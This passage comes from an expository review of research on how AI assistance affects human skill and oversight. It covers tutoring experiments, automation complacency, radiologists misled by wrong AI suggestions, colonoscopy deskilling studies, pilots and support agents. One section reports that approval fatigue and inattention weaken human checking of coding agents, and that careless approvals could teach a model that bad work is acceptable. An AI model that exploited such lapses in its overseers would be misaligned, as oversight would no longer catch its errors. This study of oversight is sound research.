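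Contractor and Reyes also pooled their results with those of 13 other randomized experiments. The average effect on learning was a gain of 0.18 standard deviations, compared with a loss of 0.19 for GPT Base. The average is a poor guide to any particular tool, since the experiments range from unrestricted chatbots to teacher-guided classroom sessions. Losses often occurred where AI could do the practice for students, and gains where it was designed to coach them. Tsipursky (2026), in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, points out that such explanations remain hypotheses because the studies did not compare the possible causes with each other in randomized tests.

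### Preventing a loss and beating ordinary practice

GPT Tutor avoided the harm that GPT Base did, but students who used it learned no more than students who used a textbook. Whether that is good enough depends on the purpose of the assisted work. If the billing programmer can use an assistant without getting worse at tracing faults, her employer benefits because it needs the software she writes with it. A school doesn't need the answers to practice problems, so a tutor that only matches the textbook gives the school nothing in return for the cost unless students also save time or enjoy the work more.

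*Designing Against Deskilling* reports an August 2026 experiment on preventing skill loss without withholding answers. In it, 704 adults in the UK practised ten fraction problems and then solved six new ones unaided. One group practised without AI. The other four had an assistant that gave guidance by default and a complete answer only when explicitly asked.

Two of those groups received "metacognitive feedback", meaning feedback on how they were learning. After each problem, a short message described how they had used the assistant, what this meant for their practice and what to notice about their own understanding next time. It did not tell them how much help to request. Two groups, one of which also got the feedback, earned points for correct answers. They got 10 points if they had used no help or only guidance, 5 if the assistant had given them an intermediate result and 1 if it had given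 them the complete answer.

| Practice condition | Problems on which people requested the complete answer | Unaided test score |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 65% |
| AI only | 18% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 13% | 67% |
| AI with points | 15% | 58% |
| AI with both | 10% | 64% |

Feedback roughly halved the odds that a person requested a complete answer (odds ratio 0.47) and raised the odds of solving a test problem by about 50% (odds ratio 1.51). People with feedback were about as likely as the AI-only group to request at least one complete answer, but less likely to do so again on the next problem. The points scheme had no significant effect on the odds of requesting a complete answer or solving a test problem. It made people consult the assistant less often, but when they did, they still mostly asked for the complete answer.

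The two groups with feedback averaged about 65.5% on the test, against 60% for the two AI groups without it and 65% for people who had practised without AI. Feedback therefore only brought AI users back to the level of ordinary practice. It is unclear whether AI alone lowered scores, because the 3-point gap between the AI-only group and the no-AI group could easily be chance. Part of the benefit of feedback also comes from the low score of the AI group that had the points scheme but no feedback. The test of the benefit was one-sided (p = 0.03), and a conventional two-sided test would give about 0.06.

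The assistant's default behaviour may have limited the harm before any feedback appeared. Fewer than 40% of the AI-only group ever requested a complete answer. In Liu and colleagues' trials, which also used fraction problems, 61% of people said they used the assistant mainly to get answers, and their later scores fell. The studies differ in other ways too, but the contrast suggests that having to ask for the answer may be enough to make some people solve the problems themselves.

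### The calculator comparison

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites two meta-analyses of calculator use in classrooms, Hembree and Dessart (1986) and Ellington (2003), which pooled 79 and 54 studies. In both, calculators improved students' operational and problem-solving skills, although teachers had worried that they would erode skill. This is strong evidence that offloading does not always weaken skill, but the pooled averages would overstate the benefit to unaided skill if they included tests that allowed calculators.

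Bastani and colleagues argue that chatbots differ from calculators because they can do a much wider range of intellectual tasks and are often wrong. Chatbots have become more accurate since the trial. By 2025 Google's Gemini Deep Think had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, so a student today is much less likely to get a wrong answer to a school problem. But greater accuracy would not necessarily help students learn. If students in the trial learned less because they copied answers, correct answers would raise their practice scores further without making them work through the problems.

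The more lasting difference is that a chatbot can take over a wider range of work. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* notes that earlier tools took over storage and calculation, while generative AI can also produce the reasoning. It treats the harm this may cause as a hypothesis with limited support so far. In the problem about parallel lines, a calculator can work out 2/3 × 2 + 3, but the student has to know that parallel lines have the same slope and how to turn a slope and a point into an equation. GPT Base could do the whole problem, including the part the lesson was meant to teach.

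Some uses of a chatbot are like using a calculator. The Middlebury students who let AI help with drafting while they read about carbon capture gave up work that the knowledge test did not measure. In a writing course, the same help would have taken away practice they needed.

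## Experiments on people who monitor automation

Unlike most students who copy a chatbot's answer, workers who hand over a task often still have to check the result. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that this checking can be harder than the task the machine took over. Her examples came from process plants and aircraft cockpits.

### The work that automation leaves behind

Bainbridge argues that designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operator. The operator then has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

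Taking over from automation requires manual skill, which fades without use. A formerly experienced operator may overcorrect and make the plant oscillate around its target. Taking over also requires knowledge of how the plant behaves. People build this knowledge by acting and seeing the results, and they recall it less easily if they seldom use it. Operators usually take over because something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than on an ordinary day.

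People who run a plant by hand keep a mental picture of its current state, and they may arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to build it. An operator who has only been watching lacks that picture when she has to act quickly, even if she has kept all her skills.

People also have trouble monitoring automation. Bainbridge cites vigilance research from 1950 in which even highly motivated people could watch a display for only about half an hour when little happened on it. An alarm can alert the operator to problems, but then somebody must notice when the alarm fails. Requiring the operator to keep a log does not ensure attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if the computer got the job because it makes better decisions than a person, the operator cannot check those decisions in detail. She can only judge whether they look acceptable, which Bainbridge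 called "an impossible task".

The most reliable systems may need the most investment in training, because they give operators the least practice. The first operators to monitor an automated plant can hide this problem, because they once ran the plant by hand and still have skills that their successors will never acquire. Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control for a short period in each shift, or practice on a simulator. But unforeseen faults cannot be simulated, so training also has to teach general strategies.

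Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, separate three problems that this argument combines. A person may miss an error because she has not followed the situation, because she defers to the machine, or because her skills have declined. Most later experiments have measured inattention and deference, not loss of skill.

### Complacency after twenty minutes

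In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people work on a simple flight simulation for four half-hour sessions. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine looked for system malfunctions. The routine missed some, and participants were supposed to catch those themselves. For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For the others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes.

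After about 20 minutes, people monitoring automation with constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures than people monitoring automation whose reliability varied. When monitoring was their only task, however, people detected failures very efficiently whether reliability was constant or varied.

The experiment measured attention rather than loss of skill, because nobody forgets how to read a gauge in 20 minutes, and people read it well when they had nothing else to do. Their good performance can be consistent with Bainbridge's claim about vigilance, since each session lasted only about as long as her limit and the system failed much more often than a good industrial one does. The billing programmer's situation is closer to the harder condition, since she approves the assistant's changes while doing other work.

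Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They found that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. According to Gan and Gan's summary of the review, they also found that experts follow an imperfect aid's wrong advice and miss problems it fails to flag, and that training and instructions have not prevented this. If so, some people will still miss errors even if their employer maintains everyone's skills.

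Changing the procedure may work better than telling people to be careful. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites evidence that people rely less on an AI's wrong advice if they must make their own decision before seeing it.

### Mammograms with wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested whether experience protects people from automation bias. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting them, with suggestions the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

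| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists performed almost equally well when the suggestions were correct. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced group was more than twice as accurate as the least experienced, but still rated most of the mammograms incorrectly. A hospital that recorded only how radiologists performed with assistance in ordinary cases would not have seen this difference.

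In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) points out that the suggestions came from a simulated system, that 12 errors in 40 is far more than a system in clinical use would make, and that no patient depended on the readings. Every reading also came with a suggestion, so the experiment does not show how the same radiologists would have rated those 12 mammograms without one. Some of the less experienced readers' errors may be due to weaker unaided skill and others to a greater willingness to defer.

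An eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews separates the two more clearly. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined the same 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the median reader found 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The readers evidently had the skill to find many of those cancers, so the drop reflects how they searched when the AI was present. The study was small, and the researchers had deliberately chosen a set of cases with many AI errors.

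People who know about AI can still be misled by its wrong advice. In a randomized trial, 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six written cases with a language model available. Those whose model gave seriously wrong advice in three of the cases reasoned less accurately than those with an unaltered model. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have reduced the harm. In another experiment in the same review, wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert.

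These experiments show what happens when the AI is wrong, but not whether using it is worthwhile overall. In a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard screening. Radiologists may miss more of the AI's errors and still find more cancers, because a good system helps them in many more cases than it misleads them.

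### Checking language models and their code

The output of a language model is often harder to check than a mark on an X-ray, because it can run to many pages and has no single correct form. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI judge's ratings of teaching videos, with errors planted among the ratings. They caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of the errors that were off by four points but only 29% of those off by two.

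A catch rate means little without the rate of false alarms, because a checker who rejects everything catches every error. Gan and Gan recommend a standard measure that uses both:

d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of correct outputs rejected)

The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 10% becomes −1.28. The experts in *EduPanel* score −0.15 + 1.28, or about 1.1. A checker who guessed would score 0, and one who caught 90% of errors at the same false-alarm rate would score about 2.6.

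This score still does not show why people miss errors. As a rough approximation, the share they catch depends on how much they examine and what they can recognize:

share of errors caught = a × k

Here a is the share of the output that a person examines properly, and k is her skill, measured as the chance that she recognizes an error in what she examines. A skilled programmer who examines half of an assistant's changes and recognizes 90% of the errors in them catches 45% of all errors. A weaker programmer who examines 90% of the changes and recognizes half of the errors in them also catches 45%. If both examined everything, the skilled programmer would catch 90% and the weaker one 50%.

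*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people review code differently when it is labelled as AI-written. The researchers tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners who reviewed four short Python files. Humans had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of an invented AI tool, and different participants saw the same passage with and without the label. Participants looked at labelled passages for longer, up to 60% longer when the code was complex. The length of their eye movements, which the researchers used as a sign of thoroughness, did not change. The researchers had planted faults in the code but did not score whether anyone found them, so it is unclear whether the extra time improved the reviews. People may also review code more carefully during an hour in front of an eye tracker than after months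 of successful releases.

Users' accounts suggest that people pay less attention when an AI performs well. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people who worked with AI agents said they checked more or less depending on the stakes, the time available, their interest and their confidence in the AI. One said that once the system is doing a good job, "then I become mindless". Some had not noticed at the time that they were checking less. Much of this adjustment is sensible, but it becomes complacency when people misjudge the stakes or the AI's reliability.

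Coding agents also ask for approval so often that people stop reading the requests. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi call this "approval fatigue" in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026). They cite research by Dhanorkar and colleagues in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would do what its plan described and that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts save time, but they fail if the plan is inaccurate or the tests miss a case. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers start overseeing an agent before they check its output, when they configure it and plan the work.

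Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", and that careless oversight could also make the AI worse. If users approve bad work without reading it, a model trained on their feedback could learn that such work is acceptable. This risk is plausible, but they did not measure it. Their evidence for the wider argument combines fatigue, deference and loss of skill, which an employer would have to address in different ways.

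### Whether less skilled people oversee AI worse

More skilled people are probably better at supervising AI, at least when it makes a mistake that takes expertise to see. The mammography experiment is the most direct evidence, because radiologists with different levels of experience differed little when the AI was right and a great deal when it was wrong. But experience can't be randomly assigned, and senior radiologists may also be more confident about disagreeing with a machine. Mitchell and colleagues report that experienced developers rely too much on agents when they work in an unfamiliar programming language, which fits this explanation. The gap in Shen and Tamkin's trial was also largest on questions about finding errors, though that test didn't involve supervising an AI.

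Skilled people cannot detect every failure of an automated system. Sánchez describes a sepsis warning system that hundreds of American hospitals adopted before anyone had independently evaluated it. A later study of 38,455 hospital stays found that the system missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. An excellent doctor could not easily have discovered this, because doctors see alerts one patient at a time, and measuring the error rates required comparing the alerts with the outcomes of thousands of patients.

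To show that people who lose skill by using AI later miss more of its errors, researchers would have to follow the same people through both steps. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) comes close. People judged news content better while an AI helped them, but afterwards they became worse at spotting fake content by themselves. Their ability to recognize real content stayed stable. The study links assistance to later missed errors, but those errors were in the news rather than in an AI's work, and people might quickly regain a skill they had so recently.

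Gan and Gan conclude that no existing evidence isolates the effect of reduced practice on how well people later detect errors on their own. They propose recording how much checking people do unaided and testing them repeatedly on new cases with planted errors. In their worked example, they estimate that a test with 100 faulty and 100 clean cases could not reliably detect the skill lost in one period, so researchers would need more cases, longer intervals or results from many people.

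A model shows how a better automated checker could weaken the skills of the staff who back it up. In the model, an organization uses the checker and also pays for staff to keep in practice. It chooses how much practice to fund and bears the full cost of any errors. Skilled staff catch some errors that the checker misses, but a better checker misses fewer, so practice is worth less while the checker works.

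| Automated checker | Share of routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | Errors caught ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

The organization with the best checker has the lowest expected costs but is the least protected on the first day of a failure. It can retrain people, but not in time for the decisions it must make that day. Unlike the reserve workers in Singh and colleagues' model, these staff also work alongside the checker, so a better checker reduces the value of their skill even if the checker fails just as often. The figures come from invented parameters, and the result could reverse for a tool that makes expert judgement more useful.

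### Checking without the skill to do the work

There is less reason to worry about lost skill where checking work is much easier than doing it. Anyone who knows the rules of Sudoku can check a completed puzzle, even if they could not have solved it. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which explanations reduced people's over-reliance on AI when checking its answer was easy compared with solving the task. Catalini and colleagues observe that the first widely adopted AI systems produced chat replies, images and short pieces of code, which people can check in seconds.

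Sánchez suggests that checking a diagnosis, by contrast, takes much the same reasoning as reaching it. This could explain a trial in which 50 physicians scored a median of 76% on difficult written cases with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Perhaps the physicians could not tell when the model was right, but the trial did not test that explanation, and they may just have written poor prompts. The result is also an argument against relying on human checkers, because if the AI does better alone than with a doctor, a doctor who overrules it may do more harm than good, at least on cases like these.

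Other AI systems can do some of the checking. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI-written reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. Some AI reviewers had examined the code behind a paper. One scientist said that a human reviewer would not have opened that code, and that if the AI was right, the paper's core data was wrong. The scientists did not always check such claims themselves. One used Claude Code, another AI tool, to check, and one accepted a point without going through the code by hand.

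Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to verify AI can produce false confidence if the systems share the same blind spots. An AI checker may also defer to its tools, as people do. *Trusting the Tool* set out to test this in models that look for security flaws.

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) shows where AI reviewers might need human help. Each of several short functions contained one planted bug. Some bugs were textbook mistakes, such as stopping a loop one step too early. Others were wrong only under an industry convention, such as dividing an annual insurance premium by 365 when the convention is to use the actual number of days. Models from three families caught between 0% and 100% of the bugs, depending on the model and on how much the code revealed about the rule. These percentages are rough because each experiment used only five functions. A second AI reviewer would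 not necessarily have helped, because the missing information was not in the code and someone who knew the rule had to write it down.

An organization can also protect itself without any skilled checker, for example by suspending the service until an outside expert arrives or by rejecting more work. In Gan and Gan's example, the least practised staff catch 21.5% of errors if they are allowed to reject 5% of correct work, and 50.6% if they are allowed to reject 20%. A billing company could accept that many false rejections for a few days, but an emergency room might not.

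Mathematics has the strongest substitute for a skilled checker. A proof assistant, such as Lean, checks every step of a formally written proof against fixed rules of logic. If it accepts the proof, the theorem follows from the stated assumptions, even if an AI found the proof and no human could have. A mathematician who has lost the ability to find proofs can rely on the result as safely as one who has not. She only needs to trust the checking program, which is much smaller than the AI, and confirm that nobody has added an extra assumption.

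The programmer still has to judge whether it is the right theorem. If she asks for a proof that a sorting program always returns a list in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list meets that condition. The statement must also require that the output contain exactly the items in the input, and a proof assistant will not detect the omission if she leaves this out. An AI might also correctly prove that every invoice total equals the sum of its rounded lines, but the invoices would be wrong if the tax rules require rounding only the total.

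To notice this, the billing programmer needs to know the tax rules and be able to read the formal statement, but she doesn't need to be able to prove it. That is much less to maintain than all of her former skill. Even this smaller skill may depend on practice, because people often discover that a definition is missing a condition when they try to use it and it fails. If AI systems also write the statements and fix the failures, she will have fewer chances to learn which conditions people tend to forget.

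## Records from clinics, cockpits and call centres

Experiments on monitoring last minutes or hours, which is long enough for attention to slip but probably too short for an expert to forget much. Some clinics, airlines and call centres have used automation for months or years, and researchers have measured how their staff perform when the automation is off.

### Polish colonoscopies before and after AI

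During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021 to mark suspected growths on the doctor's screen. The centres used the system only on some days. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before it arrived with those done on days it was off in the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after the system arrived, when doctors were still getting used to it.

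The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years of experience. The main measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma or cancer. Patients of doctors with high rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. In colonoscopies done without AI, the rate fell from 28.4% of 795 to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower than before (odds ratio 0.69).

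The rate depends on the patients as well as the doctor:

detection rate = share of patients with an adenoma × chance that the doctor finds at least one

Nobody knows how many of these patients had adenomas. If 40% did, a rate of 28.4% means that doctors found an adenoma in 71% of the patients who had one. The rate would drop to 22.4% if doctors found one in only 56% of those patients. It would also drop to 22.4% if doctors still found one in 71% of them but the share of patients with adenomas fell from 40% to 31.5%.

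The patients did change after Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more people from their waiting lists. The later patients' median age was three years lower, which should lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which should raise it. Adjusting for age and sex barely altered the result, but the age adjustment only separated patients under 60 from the rest, and the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for 37% of patients. Budzyń and colleagues also argue that greater use of sedation should have raised detection, but sedation made no detectable difference in their data.

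The workload also grew, from 795 colonoscopies to 1,382, counting those done with and without AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggested that this might have affected the results. Hurried doctors may miss more, but the researchers had no data on how long each doctor spent inspecting the bowel.

The colonoscopies done with AI also suggest that more changed than doctors' unaided skill. Doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, more than on days without it but no more than the 28.4% before AI was introduced. The same system had raised detection by about a fifth in a randomized trial, so if only unaided skill had fallen, detection with AI should have been well above 28.4%. Something seems to have lowered detection both with and without AI. It could be different patients, a heavier workload, or less careful searching that the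 AI only partly made up for.

Budzyń and colleagues also conclude from these figures that some randomized trials may overstate the benefit of AI, because the doctors in their comparison group use it the rest of the time. A trial that compared AI-on days with AI-off days would show a gain of about three points from AI, even if its arrival had made doctors worse overall.

The rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, though the men's drop could be due to chance. The five women account for about two-thirds of the shortfall in detections. Rates also fell most at the two centres where they started highest, as they would if those starting rates had been high partly by luck. Such luck is a weaker explanation for why rates fell at all four centres.

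Even if AI caused the drop, lack of practice is an unlikely reason. The doctors still did nearly half of the later colonoscopies without AI, and people with decades of experience probably do not forget in three months how to spot an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors became less focused and less motivated when working without AI. They cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopies with AI. If that habit carried over to colonoscopies without AI, the problem was closer to complacency than to deskilling, and a reminder to search carefully might have fixed it.

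van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) replied in a letter that the doctors may have moved their effort elsewhere, for example to exposing more of the bowel wall or judging which growths matter. They call this "skill reallocation" and say it is already happening, but the Polish study did not measure where the effort went. They recommend that hospitals track performance with and without AI separately and schedule periods with the AI off. The Polish doctors already had it off about half the time, so if the fall was real, that much unaided work did not prevent it. In a reply to this and other letters, Budzyń and two co-authors described their study as hypothesis-generating and called for rigorous trials.

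### Later colonoscopy studies

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The researchers measured how often a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. This is quicker to record than the adenoma rate because it doesn't require a laboratory test, but it depends on the doctor's estimate of size.

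| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced (100 to 1,000 previous colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced (more than 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Their rate afterwards looks higher than at the start, but three of the seven, all with fairly low rates, did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. Once the researchers accounted for which doctors did the procedures, the gain disappeared (odds ratio 1.03).

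For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio between the first and last phases was 0.93, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. That interval rules out a fall as steep as the Polish estimate, but not one of about five percentage points. These doctors got no measurable benefit from the AI, so they may never have relied on it much.

The results for the less experienced doctors are harder to interpret. Their later colonoscopies came on average about a year and a half after their first ones, and they might have improved over that time without AI. The study had no comparison group that trained without AI, so a flat score could mean either that AI did no harm or that it held back their learning.

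Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies could be right. During the period when researchers measured their unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The experienced Norwegian doctors did their final colonoscopies an average of about four months after those with AI, which may have been long enough for old habits to return.

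A Japanese study fits this explanation less well. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues studied a hospital that installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms. Doctors worked both with and without it for three years, much as the Polish doctors did. Their detection rate without AI did not decline, and doctors who started with high rates kept improving. Switching between working with and without AI evidently does not always weaken unaided detection.

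This study also has confounders. In 4,712 matched colonoscopies, half with AI and half without, doctors found 31 invasive cancers without AI and 16 with it. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the researchers say that unmeasured differences between the patients are the more likely explanation. Doctors also gain experience over three years, which could hide a small loss of skill. Together, the three studies give little evidence of a lasting loss of skill among experienced doctors, but they do not rule out a temporary drop in how carefully some of them search.

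### Breast screening in Sweden

The Swedish trial of AI-supported breast screening was far larger and randomly assigned the women, so it gives much better evidence about joint success. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported its final results for about 106,000 women. Two radiologists read each mammogram in the control group. In the other group, an AI system scored each mammogram for risk, sent it to one or two radiologists, and marked suspicious areas for them.

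Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. To count the cancers that screening missed, the researchers used "interval cancers", which come to light after a clear result and before the next screening, or within two years. With AI, screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and another 1.55 appeared later, so it caught 6.4 out of 7.95. Both groups had the same rate of false alarms.

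Most of the improvement came from the radiologists and the AI together finding more cancers at screening. The AI group had 82 interval cancers and the control group had 93, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that radiologists had 44% less reading to do.

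These results don't show how well the radiologists would read alone after using the system. Each radiologist also reads fewer mammograms with the system, unless they spend the saved time on other screening. A hospital could accept this loss of practice if the AI is always available and finds more cancers, but radiologists still have to recognize its mistakes, and in earlier experiments wrong suggestions misled even experienced readers.

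If the same radiologists read for both groups, the control group could provide some evidence about skill, because researchers could check whether the radiologists' detection rate without AI fell during the trial. They would have to allow for changes in the women screened. Random assignment alone would not show whether skill had declined, because it compares groups of women, not radiologists before and after exposure to AI. Many Swedish regions have already begun to adopt the system. Once a region uses it for every woman, routine records will no longer show how well radiologists perform without it.

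### What airline pilots retain

Pilots have worked with automation much longer than radiologists have. An autopilot moves the controls, a flight director shows pilots which control movements to make, and a flight management computer tracks the aircraft's position and follows the route. Another system warns the crew when equipment fails. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, switched off different combinations of these systems while 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator.

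The pilots averaged almost 18,000 hours of flying, about three-quarters of them in aircraft with a flight management computer. All had learned to fly on basic instruments. Eleven said they at least sometimes turned off the autopilot to maintain their skills, but only two also turned off the flight director. None still practised navigating by radio beacons without the computer's route.

The pilots' steering skills held up well. On the way to the airport, they strayed from an assigned speed by more than 10 knots in 4 of 48 cases with full automation, 11 of 48 with the autopilot off, and 7 of 48 with the flight director off as well. These differences could be due to chance. The pilots made few errors on the approach to the runway. The hardest phase was the "missed approach", in which a pilot abandons the landing and climbs away. During this phase, pilots in one of the two manual conditions strayed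 from 12 of 32 assigned speeds. Casner and colleagues concluded that steering skills were mostly intact but might benefit from more practice.

Pilots had more trouble with the thinking that automation usually does for them. Nearly all could still tune a radio beacon, but when navigating without the computer they missed 5 of 32 assigned altitudes, by an average of 4,686 feet. Errors that large suggest pilots lost track of what came next, since even poor steering rarely takes an aircraft so far off. They also struggled to recognize faulty instruments when the researchers secretly disabled the warnings. Casner told Inside Science that a pilot flying without these aids must build a mental picture of the flight, "rely on it, and update it".

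Attention may explain part of this difference. When researchers asked pilots what they were thinking about, the pilots reported something other than the flight 20% of the time on autopilot and 7% of the time when flying by hand on basic instruments. Pilots' performance on the thinking tasks was related to how much their minds wandered while automation was flying. Following along with the computer might therefore preserve navigation skills, but the association does not establish this, because pilots who are less interested in navigation may both daydream more and navigate worse.

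Casner and colleagues had no earlier scores for these pilots. They inferred that skills had been lost from the gap between the pilots' steering and thinking skills, but navigating without a computer may always have been the harder task. An older experiment partly addresses this problem. In 1971, Mengelkoch and colleagues trained people to fly on instruments and tested them after four months without flying. They had kept their steering skills, but their ability to remember procedures and keep track of the flight had declined significantly. However, those people had stopped flying altogether, whereas airline pilots keep watching the automation do the work.

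### Air France 447 and rules on practice

The best-known accident in this debate is the crash of Air France flight 447, which fell into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 while flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. All 228 people on board died. According to the 2012 final report of the BEA, France's air accident investigation bureau, ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. One pilot pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift. A stall warning sounded, but the crew never recognized that the plane had stalled and so did not recover.

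The accident resembles one of Bainbridge's ironies, in which an unpractised crew has to take over in an emergency. But the BEA noted that the pilots had received no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed readings, so they may never have had the skill they needed (never-skilling). Even a well-practised crew could have failed because of the confusing displays and warnings that the BEA described. We cannot tell from one accident how much each of these factors contributed, or whether automation makes flying more dangerous overall.

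In response, the BEA recommended exercises in handling stalls, including at high altitude. In January 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration also urged airlines to give pilots opportunities to fly by hand in suitable conditions, but set no minimum number of hours.

Casner and colleagues describe older American rules that let pilots go almost two years without flying if they fly by sight and without passengers, but only six months if they fly on instruments. They trace this difference to research showing that thinking skills fade faster. The research supports a shorter limit for instrument flying, but not any particular number of months. It also concerns pilots who are not flying, so it does not establish how much manual practice an airline pilot needs when automation does most of the flying.

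In Casner and colleagues' experiment, pilots who reported more recent practice did not steer significantly better during arrival or approach. With only 16 pilots, the researchers could easily have missed a modest benefit. An airline could test the advice properly by randomly assigning pilots different amounts of manual flying and examining them in a simulator a year later.

What those pilots practised would matter. A pilot who turns off the autopilot but follows the flight director along the computer's route is mainly practising steering, the skill that seems to last best. To practise navigation, she would have to work out the aircraft's position and next step herself, then compare her answer with the computer's. She could do this with the autopilot on.

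### Customer support during software outages

Automation may also teach people something they retain when it is off. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 customer-support agents who were given an assistant that suggested replies. Agents got it at different times, so the researchers could compare those who already had it with those still waiting. With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents became both faster and better. The best agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly.

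The software sometimes failed without warning, so the researchers could measure how agents performed without it during ordinary work. Agents were still more productive during these outages than they had been before the assistant was introduced. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), a technology writer who summarized the research, reports that the lasting gains were largest among agents who had used the assistant more and followed its suggestions more closely.

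Outages have an advantage over planned tests because agents could not prepare for them or save their easiest customers for when the assistant was off. But agents also improve with experience, so comparing their work during an outage with their own earlier work overstates how much they learned from the assistant, unless the comparison adjusts for experience. Agents who followed suggestions closely may also have been keener to learn from the start. And because outages are brief, an agent may just remember a reply from the day before.

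Still, the result suggests that following an assistant doesn't always leave people less skilled. One reason may be that the suggestions showed weaker agents how stronger ones work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that low-skilled agents began to communicate more like highly skilled ones, and that the assistant helped most with fairly rare problems. An agent who sends a suggested reply also soon learns whether it solved the customer's problem. Working this way is more like practising with good examples and quick feedback than copying the answer to an equation.

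The experts' results are less encouraging. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a large randomized experiment with customer-service agents at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. Weaker agents again gained most from an AI assistant, while top agents received lower customer ratings and resolved fewer problems. These results measure performance with the assistant available, so they do not show deskilling. The assistant may have distracted the top agents or offered them replies worse than their own, in which case their performance would recover as soon as they ignored it. The researchers left its effects on long-run learning and deskilling to future work.

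### Comparing the four fields

The studies differ in ways that could affect whether people keep, lose or gain skill.

| Field | Prior expertise | Exposure | Feedback on mistakes | Practice that remained | Unaided performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopy, Poland | 8 to 39 years | About 3 months | Little when a doctor misses a growth | Almost half of colonoscopies without AI | Lower, cause disputed |
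| Breast screening, Sweden | Qualified radiologists | Trial enrolled women for 20 months | Missed cancers may appear up to two years later | People still read every mammogram, but with AI support | Not measured |
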